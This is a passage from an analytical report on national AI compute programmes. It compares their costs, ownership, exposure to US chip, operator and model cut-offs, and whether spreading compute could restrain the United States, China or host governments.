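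South Africa isn't on the American licence list, so Cassava's main obstacle there is finance. Egypt is on the list. In September, Cassava and Vodafone Egypt launched a service there that rents Nvidia GPUs to government bodies and businesses, according to *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026).

Lokshin's model is less useful for Cassava than for Firebird, because Cassava mostly sells to Africans. A Nigerian start-up may trust an African operator more than an American one, and the sovereignty premium would then favour Cassava. But Cassava still depends on a single American chip supplier, Nvidia. *Nvidia Investigation Highlights How Much Africa’s AI Build-Out Depends on One Supplier* (Whitehead, 2026) pointed this out in November, when the future of Nvidia's chief executive was in doubt.

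### Argentina's wind and Brazil's customers

Patagonia has strong, steady wind, and Argentina isn't on the American licence list. In October 2025 OpenAI and the Argentine company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for "Stargate Argentina", a 500-megawatt site in Patagonia that could cost $25 billion. Sur Energy would organise the construction and OpenAI would buy the compute. Lokshin still described it as a proposal in July 2026.

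The obstacle is again the cost of borrowing, because Argentina defaulted on its foreign debt as recently as 2020. An extra 10 percentage points of interest on $25 billion would cost $2.5 billion a year. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, all the electricity for 500 megawatts would cost about $220 million a year, less than a tenth as much. A long contract with OpenAI would help, because banks could then lend on the strength of OpenAI's payments instead of Argentina's credit record. The government has also tried to reassure large investors with a law that promises them stable tax and currency rules for 30 years.

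Brazil attracts far more investment than its place in the cost ranking would suggest, probably because it has over 200 million potential users. Malaysia's early growth came partly from demand in neighbouring Singapore, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024). Kyrgyzstan has seven million people and no neighbour with demand comparable to Singapore's.

A country can also use compute for its own purposes without exporting it. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a national model good enough for public services, though not close to the frontier, for $8–14 million on H100s or $19–32 million on the older A100s. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly estimate that matching a 2023 model this year would cost under $10 million, even if the original training run cost tens of millions.

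### Renting abroad

Most countries with little or no AI compute could rent it from a foreign cloud. On the assumptions above, an H100 that never sits idle costs its owner $1.10 an hour. If renting one costs $2 an hour, owning is cheaper only when the chip is busy more than 55% of the time. If financing adds 29 cents an hour to the owner's costs, the chip must be busy about 70% of the time. Users of India's public scheme occupied 22% of the committed chips, and use of South Korea's first state purchase reached 52%, so a small country that buys a cluster could easily waste money.

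Poor countries don't rent much compute either. High-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries almost nothing, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. Poorer countries may lack trained staff, fast connections or dollars more than they lack chips, and a domestic cluster would fix only some of those shortages. Renting also leaves a ministry exposed to foreign governments' orders, as happened to Britain when it lost access to Fable 5.

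Running AI workloads abroad can be much cleaner. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) modelled a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would draw up to 2.35 megawatts with cooling. The figures are rough estimates from national averages.

| Location | Water per year, evaporative cooling | CO₂ per year |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 34.3 million litres | 9,624 tonnes |
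| Bangladesh | 32.0 million litres | 14,330 tonnes |
| India | 22.9 million litres | 13,795 tonnes |
| Kenya | 13.7 million litres | 1,964 tonnes |
| Oregon, United States | not given | 1,647 tonnes |
| Sweden | not given | 412 tonnes |

Bangladesh could cut its emissions by 97% by renting compute in Sweden, while Kenya would gain little by renting it in Oregon. Water is a weaker objection to a cluster of this size. At the 500 litres per person per day that Syed and colleagues give for the UAE, the country consumes 34.3 million litres in about nine minutes. Immersion cooling, which puts the servers in a bath of liquid, would cut the cluster's water use by 98%. A poor town that relies on a single well would still have good reason to object.

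The cluster's electricity use is the more serious drawback. Its 2.35 megawatts could supply about 41,000 homes that each used 500 kilowatt-hours a year, and 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. But many of them need power lines rather than more power stations, so blocking a data centre wouldn't necessarily give them electricity.

### Sharing a cluster

Neighbouring countries can share a cluster that none of them could fill alone. If eight countries each need 500 GPUs on an ordinary day and 1,500 on their busiest, eight separate clusters would need 12,000 GPUs. A shared cluster might need only half as many if the busy days didn't coincide. Cassava already shares compute in a somewhat similar way. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) arranged access to Cassava's compute for organisations working in eight African countries. Cassava also signed a preliminary agreement with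 Mauritius Telecom this November to widen access further, according to XOL Africa's *Cassava Technologies, Mauritius Telecom partner to expand AI infrastructure and education* (2026).

An arrangement between governments would be harder. They would have to agree on who gets the chips when there aren't enough for everyone, and the host government could inspect or seize the machines. Governments can distrust their neighbours as much as they distrust the US government, so a Kenyan ministry might rent computing power from South Africa to train a language model but keep its tax records at home. Funding is another problem. Syed and colleagues report that 49 African states have endorsed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, but an endorsement doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

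### A small site at home

For confidential records, a small inference site makes more sense than a training cluster. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100, so a ministry could start with a few dozen chips and add more as use grew. Even 1,024 H100s would cost about $26 million at list price. Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* describes a managed service of this kind, announced in October, that runs Nvidia's open models on local machines.

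Syed and colleagues also favour small models and inference close to the user for countries short of power and water. A small site with local staff could keep running through a dispute with a foreign supplier, which Firebird's cluster might not. The small site would give the country no leverage over the United States or China, and training even a modest national model there would be slow. The government could instead rent foreign chips for a few months to train the model, then bring the weights home.

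## How the national programmes compare

The table shows where the programmes stood in early December 2026. Nvidia designed the chips at every working site listed. "Keeps running" refers to operation during a dispute with the United States.

| Programme | Who pays | Who owns and operates | Largest working site, in H100-equivalents | Main users | Keeps running? | Can withhold? | Can train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
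| India | Users, with a state subsidy | Indian cloud companies | 4,100 (Sarvam's allocation) | Start-ups, public bodies, universities | Yes, for a few years | Little | Yes, about a year behind open-weight rivals |
| France | Private investors | Mistral | Up to 35,000 | Mistral, Microsoft | Yes, for some years | Little | Yes, below the frontier |
| EU gigafactories | Investors and public buyers | European-led groups | None yet (the public JUPITER has 24,000) | Companies, public bodies | Mostly | ASML's machines | Not at the frontier |
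| United Kingdom | The state | Universities | 5,400 | Researchers, start-ups | Yes, without the best models | Little | Modest models |
| Japan | Companies and the state | Domestic companies, a state institute | 13,700 (all SoftBank's clusters) | Companies, researchers | Yes, for years | Chip materials, at high cost | Good models in Japanese |
| South Korea | The state and large companies | Domestic companies | 10,000 | Companies, model developers | Yes, for years | Memory, at high cost | Yes, good open-weight models |
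| UAE | State-linked investors, American companies | G42 and Microsoft own, American companies operate | 7,000–26,000 (Microsoft's) | Mostly foreign customers | Mostly not | Money and sites, both replaceable | Yes, but it rents out most chips |
| Saudi Arabia | A state fund and lenders | Humain, Amazon | Not public | Foreign customers, later | Unclear | Money and sites, both replaceable | No competitive model yet |
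| Armenia | Firebird's investors | Firebird, an American company | Up to 15,000 | American companies | Not reliably | Nothing | No |

The eight sites of known size total about 130,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had nearly twice as many in December 2025.

Domestic operators run the largest listed sites in India, France, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and none of these sites has more than 35,000 H100-equivalents. American companies will run the gigawatt campuses planned in Abu Dhabi and Visakhapatnam. Japan's Noetra is the main exception, because a Japanese company will control its much larger cluster, due in 2028.

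No country in the table got its bargaining power from a compute cluster. Korean memory, Japanese photoresists and Dutch lithography machines all come from companies much older than these programmes. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) seems to go too far in arguing that the United States requires the Gulf's energy and capital to build new compute. The Gulf monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total, and American companies can find power elsewhere if they are willing to wait.

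For training, the source of the money seems to matter less than how the chips' owners divide them up. Sarvam used subsidised chips and Mistral rented its own for years, but both had thousands of chips for months at a time.

### Why some programmes build and others announce

In their Carnegie paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy model the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in each of ten countries. They add up twelve years of revenue and a resale value, subtract the costs, and discount future amounts at about 6% a year.

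The American version is worth roughly $10 billion. Opening a year late costs its owner about 5.5% of that, or $550 million. Either doubling the electricity price or losing typical state tax breaks ($338 million) would cost less.

Most of that loss follows directly from the discount rate. If the owner receives the same $10 billion a year later, it loses:

$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) = about $570 million

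A company that trains its own models would lose more, since its rivals would be using their chips in the meantime.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate time to power at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If sales of new compute keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will be about five times today's level when a site started now in the UAE gets power, and about 25 times today's level when one started now in Germany does.

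The grid connection is usually the slowest step. The paper lists waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany, more than five around Tokyo and under three in Malaysia. The shorter wait may help explain Malaysia's boom. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. American developers often avoid the wait by burning gas on site, which cuts the estimated time from 30 months to 18. Texas took eleven days to approve the gas turbines at Abilene. Moving this fast can harm people living nearby, as xAI ran turbines at its first Colossus site before it had formal air permits.

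Many announced projects may never have been serious. Industry insiders cited in the paper say that two-thirds of data centres' requests for power "vanish" when grid operators ask the developers to pay. Charging for a place in the queue would therefore help the serious projects, at almost no cost to the state.

Time to power explains the pace of the private campuses better than that of the public programmes. India's public pool grew quickly because cloud companies already had many of the chips. The EU spent almost two years changing its rules and arranging budgets before it could choose any builders, and South Korea twice offered terms for its national computing centre that nobody accepted. The model excludes these delays because it measures time only from when a project has its main permits and a plan for power.

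### What a high rank means

The UAE ranks first among the ten countries, and a site there is worth about 3.5% more than one in the US. Germany ranks last. India is fifth but would be second if it could build a year faster. Its tax holiday could save the owner of an eligible site over half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year earlier would, but the Indian treasury would bear the cost.

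Phillips-Robins and colleagues value sites from the perspective of a hyperscaler that pays for them out of its own profits. A high rank therefore means that a country is attractive to companies such as Microsoft, not that its government controls what they build. The UAE ranks first but has less control over its largest clusters than France or Japan has over theirs. A company like Cassava in Africa, which pays far more for capital, would get much less value from the same site.

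The rankings leave out some important costs and countries:

- **The war with Iran.** The main ranking ignores it, but the paper tests two scenarios. If the war delays construction by six months and moderately raises building and insurance costs, a site in the UAE is worth 1.7% less than an American one. With a year's delay and higher costs, the UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.
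- **Early permitting.** The months or years a developer spends finding land and getting the first permits don't count. A country with slow planning offices can therefore look faster than it is.
- **Japan, Saudi Arabia and Armenia.** None of them is among the ten countries.

The timelines are also uncertain. The Emirati figure depends largely on a forecast for Stargate UAE, which was still under construction in late November. The researchers have moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates for every country except the United States.

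Revenue is a bigger uncertainty than location. The model assumes that a Blackwell GPU earns $10 an hour at first, in every country, and is busy 70% of the time. A 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to the site's value. If the value falls at the same rate when revenue drops, a drop of about 60% would make the site worthless. India's tender price for a B200 is about $3.40 an hour, 66% below the assumption.

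Google will probably charge prices at its Indian campus closer to those it charges elsewhere, so this matters more to Indian operators that depend on local customers. For the big American clouds, equal revenue is a fair approximation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Google and Amazon charged within about 10% of the same price for H100-generation chips in most of the countries. Prices in South Korea were 23% higher, so the country may deserve a higher rank.

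### Where a company is based and where it produces

A country can have a place in the AI supply chain because a supplier has its headquarters there or because production takes place there. The Cambridge researchers Liu and Turobov divide the supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data centre capacity, and record separately which ones each country's companies supply and which ones come from its territory.

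Companies based in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one is supplied from Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies supply one element, but four are supplied from Vietnam's territory, including the packaging and testing of chips. The Swiss government can put pressure on head offices and the Vietnamese government can inspect or tax factories, but neither necessarily controls the product.

A country can host data centres and chip companies that foreign firms run or own. Firebird's cluster is in Armenia, but the company that runs it is in San Francisco. Arm has its headquarters in Britain, but a Japanese company owns most of it, and other companies abroad make chips from its designs.

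These counts are a poor measure of bargaining power. Several companies that supply the same element count as one position, so South Korea's two large memory makers together add no more to the total than one small supplier of something easy to replace. To judge its bargaining power, a government would need to know which of its positions other countries couldn't do without for a year.

Liu and Turobov also compared the 137 elements of the supply chain with 117 policy documents. About a third of references concerned four elements: public investment, standards, rules for hosting data, and national datasets. A third of the elements didn't appear at all. Governments tend to write about the finished product, such as a language model, and leave out the materials, packaging and network equipment it depends on, even when their own companies supply them.

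Some governments do pay attention to hardware. Japan's documents emphasise chipmaking equipment, and Britain's £1.1 billion package is meant to make the country a leader in AI hardware (Koopman, 2026, *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*). Governments may also support industries that their AI strategies leave out, as when a ministry supports a chemical company under a general industrial law. But a government needs to know its industrial strengths to use them in negotiations. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers can gain more influence by combining complementary strengths than by seeking an independence they can't reach.

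### Chips, operators and models

The United States could stop chip deliveries, order American operators to withdraw, or cut off access to American models. The effects would differ greatly between programmes. In the table, "decays" means that a cluster keeps working but gradually loses chips and falls behind.

| Programme | No new chips | American operators withdraw | No access to closed American models |
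|---|---|---|---|
| India's public pool | Decays | Continues | Continues with Sarvam's or other open-weight models |
| Mistral's data centres | Decay | Continue | Continue with Mistral's models |
| EU gigafactories | Never open | Continue, except for parts that hyperscalers run | Continue with European or other open-weight models |
| British public machines | Decay | Continue | Continue with open-weight models |
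| Japanese subsidised clusters | Decay | Continue | Continue with Japanese or other open-weight models |
| South Korean domestic clusters | Decay, and most promised GPUs never arrive | Continue | Continue with LG's or other open-weight models |
| Stargate UAE | Stops growing, or never opens | Stops | OpenAI's services stop |
| Saudi projects | Mostly never open | Amazon's region stops, Humain's own sites may continue | Continue with open-weight models |
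| Firebird in Armenia | Decays | Stops | Continues with open-weight models |

A chip embargo would do the least damage on the first day but the most over several years. Companies normally replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, so a cluster bought in 2026 would normally be due for replacement between 2029 and 2032. A government, which doesn't need to make a profit, could keep it running for longer.

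Countries still waiting for most of their planned chips, such as South Korea and Armenia, would lose the most. Brookings (2026) concludes that no country can separate entirely from AI's global supply chains, and none of these programmes has a supplier that could replace Nvidia for large-scale training.

An operator's withdrawal takes effect within hours, but it affects only clusters that foreign companies run. The Gulf and Armenia are the most exposed to this. Britain, India and South Korea will become more exposed as American companies finish their sites there. Even if a host government got the servers running again, it would have no claim to the operator's models.

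**Access to a model** can be lost just as quickly, wherever the chips are. In June 2026, Fable 5 stopped working for customers everywhere. George Williamson, head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, has since said that the country needs its own AI so that it doesn't depend on foreign systems that others could cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). Domestic chips help only if their users have another model to run on them.

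Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a locally stored model also falls behind without regular updates from its developer. Developers in France, India and South Korea could keep improving their own models with the chips already installed. Britain and the Gulf states would have to rely more on whatever models foreign developers still published.

The United States could do all three at once, and a cluster would then keep working only if local staff ran it and its users had already stored a model. Storing the model is by far the cheapest precaution, since even one as large as Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard disk. Training a team to run a cluster without its foreign operator takes much longer. No preparation in India or France would replace the next delivery of chips from Nvidia.

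## Whether spreading compute restrains the United States and China

A minister can defend a national cluster on ordinary grounds, such as cheaper chips for researchers or safer storage for health records. Some supporters also claim that the world would be less subject to American and Chinese decisions if many countries had AI compute of their own. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* connects France's partnerships with the UAE and India to a search for a "third pole" of AI power. The claim depends on four premises:

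1. National programmes raise other countries' share of the world's AI compute.
2. Hosting a cluster gives a government control over it.
3. Control lets the government refuse something to the United States or China, or carry on without them.
4. Enough governments would use this power independently of both.

A programme can be worth its cost even if some of these are false, but it would then do little to restrain either power.

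### Growing without gaining share

World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If a country doubles its own compute in a year, its share of the total still shrinks:

2 / 3.3 = 0.61

The country keeps 61% of its former share. Growth was slower, at 2.6-fold, in the most recent year Epoch AI measured, and at that rate the country would keep 77%.

Countries outside the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI compute. To double that share in a year when total compute grows 2.6-fold, they would have to buy about 47% of all new chips, assuming nobody retired old ones. In the first half of 2026, the United States reportedly acquired 78% of new chips, which left 22% for all other countries, including China.

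The largest sites are pulling ahead even faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A 100-megawatt site in Germany takes an estimated 42 months to go from approval to its first running chips. If the trend continued for that long, the record would double six times, to 64 times its level at approval.

The rapid growth in AI compute may not last. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they aren't statistically significant. American companies may also run short of sites at home. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite an estimate that the United States added only around 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023. AI data centres worldwide will probably need more than 100 gigawatts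 by 2030. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres. Other countries' share of compute could therefore rise even if their own programmes fail, because American companies would build there and bring their chips with them.

How much a falling share of world compute matters depends on what a government wants the compute for. A health ministry that needs 500 GPUs to run a model can still run it when the world total triples. But a government that wants to compete in training, or to threaten to withhold its compute from the rest of the world, has to keep pace with global growth.

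### How many holders there are

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each holder's share and adding up the squares. Dividing one by that sum gives the effective number of holders. For example, ten countries with 10% each count as ten.

For AI compute, Epoch AI gives the United States 72% and China about 10%. Suppose, for simplicity, that eighteen other countries have 1% each:

1 / (0.72² + 0.10² + 18 × 0.01²) = 1 / 0.530 = about 1.9

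The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions.

| Assumption | United States | China | Eighteen others together | Effective holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by location | 72% | 10% | 18% | 1.9 |
| The others double at America's expense | 54% | 10% | 36% | 3.2 |
| Sites that American companies operate abroad count as American | 82% | 10% | 8% | 1.5 |
| The others double, but American companies still operate 56% of their compute | 74% | 10% | 16% | 1.8 |

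Doubling the eighteen countries' compute slightly lowers the effective number if compute is counted by who operates it and American companies keep their 56% share, by value, of AI projects abroad. The doubling seems to make a big difference only when the count ignores who operates the compute.

The index has other weaknesses. It responds mostly to the largest share, so it would also rise, to 2.7, if China took those eighteen percentage points from the United States and no other country gained. It does not account for cooperation. If the eighteen countries formed a bloc that acted as one, the effective number would fall from 1.9 to 1.8, although the bloc would be much harder to ignore than its members had been separately. It also counts a thousand small inference sites the same as one training cluster with equal total capacity.

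Counting compute by country also hides how much individual companies control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than was located in all countries outside the United States and China combined. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 8.5% of all the chips sold. Competition between Google and OpenAI restrains both companies commercially, but it does much less to restrain the US government, which can give orders to both.

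### What a host controls

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy make a good case for hosting. A government can more easily regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk money into its territory than one that serves it from another continent. It can insist on local partners and keeping certain data in the country. They also expect hosts to have a substantial say in which safety tests developers must run and which uses are allowed.

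That last expectation seems too optimistic for a country that offers only a site. If a developer dislikes the host's rules, it can serve users from data centres in another country as soon as it finds spare capacity, and it can put its next training cluster elsewhere. Giving up a large market is harder. The EU can set rules for models that its 450 million people use, whether the chips are in Finland or Texas.

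About 70% of sovereign AI projects also involve at least one foreign partner, according to an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Four-fifths of these partners are American.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that a host doesn't automatically control the models that companies train on its soil. But the host government does control the electricity, so it can stop a cluster by cutting the power, without needing passwords or engineers. Keeping the cluster running for its own purposes is much harder. Hosting therefore gives a government more power to deny compute to others than to use it itself.

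### An OPEC for compute

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of AI infrastructure could gain something like the power that oil producers in OPEC have in energy markets. They write that even a single-digit percentage of world supply would probably be enough to do real harm if its host could credibly take it offline.

The oil market gives some support to that figure. In late 1973, Arab producers withdrew about 7% of the world's oil output, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Compute is also scarce now. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU hour had risen about 30% this year, as Anthropic and OpenAI bought more capacity. If 5% of the world's compute disappeared overnight, prices would surely rise again, and customers who had to keep their data in the affected country would suffer most.

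The shortage would be brief, however. At 2.6-fold growth a year, new compute would replace a 5% loss in about twenty days and a 9% loss in about five weeks. Oil output grows by one or two per cent in a typical year, so importers in 1973 could not expect new wells to make up the shortfall by the end of the year.

Withholding compute would also lose the host money. Suppose a group of oil producers sells 50 of the world's 100 barrels at $1 each. If it cuts its sales to 43 barrels and the price doubles, it earns $86 instead of $50. OPEC's members were in roughly this position in 1973, with about half of the world's output. A country that shuts down its 5% of the world's compute earns nothing, while the owners of the other 95% collect the higher price. It also can't sell the unused GPU hours later, as an oil producer can with oil left in the ground. At $2 an hour each, leaving a million H100-equivalents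 idle for a month would lose the host about $1.4 billion.

No country outside the United States and China seems to have even 5%. The whole EU has less, and Stargate UAE might have about 2% when finished. A bloc could reach the threshold, but every member would be tempted to keep its own clusters running and profit while the others shut theirs down.

The sites a host could run by itself are much too small for such a threat. The largest in the national programmes have at most 35,000 H100-equivalents, and the world adds that much compute in less than a day. A gigawatt campus is large enough that American companies would notice if it stopped, but a host such as Abu Dhabi depends on their rent and would probably lose more than the companies would.

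A host country can more realistically use its taxes and permits to get money or computing time, but doing so is unlikely to change how the United States or China behaves.

### What oil producers had that chip buyers lack

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares today's sales of "sovereign" AI with the struggle of oil-producing states, over much of the twentieth century, to control an industry that foreign companies had built on their land. Those companies held concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights to land with oil. Aramco, then an American company, presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in building a modern nation, much as Nvidia now speaks of partnership with the governments that buy its chips.

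Contracts could also limit what the two sides argued about. In Iran, a British oil company answered disputes over royalties with mathematical formulas. Officials could then bargain over the terms of a formula, while the talks left out who should control the reserves. Producing states got better contracts in the 1970s, but those that could not scrutinise the companies' operations could still have little more than token authority. A government makes a similar mistake if it negotiates for 20% of a cluster's hours without asking who holds the administrator passwords.

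Formal ownership did not end the dependence either. Many local workers had learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and the paper recommends asking how much of this training would be useful with another company's products. Nvidia's NeMo model-building software is free to download, but commercial use requires a licence starting at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that price, licences for a national cluster of 10,000 GPUs would cost $45 million a year.

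The comparison fails because oil companies needed access to a scarce resource in the host country, whereas AI companies bring the scarce resource with them. They want land, electricity and customers from the host, and many countries have these. The law also differs. A 1962 United Nations resolution declared that nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, which helped governments defend nationalisation, but imported GPUs are not natural resources.

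Iran nationalised its oil in 1951. The British company that had produced it withdrew its staff and kept buyers away, and exports almost stopped until after the 1953 coup, which Britain and the United States supported. But Iran still had the oil, and sold it for decades. A government can seize a compute cluster only once, because the supplier will not replace the chips. Its share of world compute would then shrink as other countries added more.

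Saudi Arabia granted an oil concession to an American company in 1933 and finished buying Aramco in 1980, so it had 47 years to train engineers and renegotiate. The chips in a cluster are out of date in about six years, but skills last longer. Training people is therefore a better investment than buying a particular set of machines for a government that hopes to repeat what the oil states did.

### Pooling what the middle powers have

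About 8% of the world's compute is outside the United States and China and not operated by American companies. OpenAI alone was using an estimated 10–15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If every other country gave all its independent chips to a single developer, that developer would still have somewhat less compute than OpenAI, and it would be spread over several continents. Middle powers can still combine money, staff and diplomatic influence, and existing proposals differ in how they would do this.

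*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied governments and companies pool funds for the infrastructure that frontier training requires. It projects that a frontier run could use 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 5,000 times its figure for GPT-4. On the assumptions used for Sarvam's cluster, finishing such a run in six months would take about 16 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as the whole world had in operation at the end of 2025. At the projected cost of Stargate UAE, that capacity would cost around $300 billion, ten times as much as the EU's gigafactory programme, though better chips should make it cheaper by 2030. The United States would lead the proposed partnership, so the other members would get a share of a frontier cluster but would still depend on Washington.

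A cluster needs a developer, so some people want a joint laboratory, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Member states would own the machines, employ the researchers and have the trained weights. Having the weights would protect them from losing a model as they lost Fable 5. The members would have to agree on where to put the cluster, who may use the weights and whether one government can veto a release. They would also need far more money than CERN, whose annual budget is under $2 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president has testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

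Woodward and Rogoyski recommend guarantees of continued access to American models. This is the cheapest option, but it depends most on American goodwill. After a cut-off, the United States can restore access selectively, as it did for trusted partners in June. This rewards governments that align with Washington and could also break up a coalition. If ten governments protested together, Washington could restore access for the three it needed most.

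Countries too small for any of these can still bargain as a group. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an AI guide for the Forum of Small States, which has 108 members, and presented it at the United Nations in 2024. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* describes its approach as combining demand and talent through coalitions. Countries that ordered inference capacity together could get better prices and contract terms than they would separately, even if the supplier were American.

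### The case for siding with Washington

Many allies may do better by staying close to the United States than by joining a bloc without it. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea can already buy the best American chips without a licence for ordinary domestic use. A bloc that set out to oppose Washington would risk losing this access before it had a replacement. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy acknowledge that worries about American reliability are understandable, but consider American technology, capital and leadership indispensable. They expect blocs of middle powers, such as those they associate with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, either to be too small to compete with China or to push democracies into unequal partnerships with states that don't share their principles.

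They propose instead a loose network of democracies led by the United States. The allies would contribute sites, electricity and money. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Members would speed up permits for each other's investments, do joint research on AI security and report incidents under common standards.

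This plan for building more compute in democracies is convincing, and it would make the United States less dependent on the Gulf, but it would do little to restrain the United States. In June 2026, the month the proposal came out, Washington cut off its closest allies along with everyone else, and a loose network would not have prevented that order.

Allies could ask for more in exchange for their sites. American companies want land and grid connections abroad, so governments could make permits for later phases of a campus conditional on published criteria for any cut-off and a notice period. A president could still break the agreement in an emergency, but American companies with unfinished campuses would have a reason to object. The allies would have to make the demand together, because a company refused a permit in Finland could build in Canada.

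### Restraining Washington

National clusters can restrain the United States a little by weakening its threats to cut off access to American models. If a British hospital can run a stored model on local chips, a US order withdrawing an American model does less damage, so Washington gains less by threatening to issue one. This works even for a country with a tiny share of world compute, but it does not stop the United States from training whatever models it wants.

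Repeated cut-offs would probably push more countries to prepare in this way. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how a state at the hub of a network can exclude others from it or monitor what passes through. Using that power encourages the others to leave. Europe built Galileo, for example, and Russia and China also built their own satellite navigation systems. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so each cut-off would lose them customers. That revenue did not prevent the June order, but it gives the companies a reason to resist the next one.

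An international agreement could restrain both powers more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, and would be the first members of the coalition's executive council. Other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development might join later, but the draft favours having few parties to keep the agreement flexible. A country that supplies essential memory or lithography machines would have a strong claim to a seat. Hosting one large cluster would give a country a weaker claim, although inspectors would need its cooperation. Spreading clusters across more countries would also create more places where someone could secretly break the agreement.

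### Restraining Beijing

Spreading clusters across more countries would do little to help China overtake the United States. If the other countries doubled their share and the whole increase came out of the American share, the United States would still have more than five times as much AI compute as China. Spreading clusters would also do little to restrain China, because Chinese companies operate very little AI compute abroad and China's government does not depend on foreign clusters for its own services.

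Chinese developers want to rent foreign chips because American controls limit what they can buy. Countries such as Malaysia could refuse to host them, which gives host countries more leverage over China than over the United States. But the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for large rentals, so the US government now makes much of that decision for the hosts. Supplying chipmaking materials and machines gives other countries more leverage over China than renting out chips does. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States, and companies in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply some of what China lacks.

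National clusters may even increase China's influence, because many of their users will run Chinese open-weight models and depend on Beijing to allow the release of new ones.

### Restraining the host's own rulers

A country can become more independent of foreign powers without its people gaining any protection from their own government. Iran's oil industry is an example. During the Cold War, foreign oil companies and Iran's political elite both treated independent trade unions as a Communist threat, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. In negotiations with the companies, Iranian nationalists repeatedly demanded more Iranian managers, but not an end to the repression of workers.

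AI may make rulers less dependent on the people they govern, both in the Gulf monarchies and in other countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite this as a reason to keep most AI compute in democracies, but elected leaders could also misuse that compute.

A foreign operator sometimes protects people from the host country's government. In 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported reports about how the ministry used the company's cloud. No company could have done that if the ministry had run an open-weight model on its own cluster. Such a system would keep working through an American cut-off, whether a hospital or a secret police force relied on it.

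The remaining checks have to come from inside the country. Parliamentary committees in Britain and India can ask who uses the public machines and for what, but in Saudi Arabia the king appoints the members of the national assembly.
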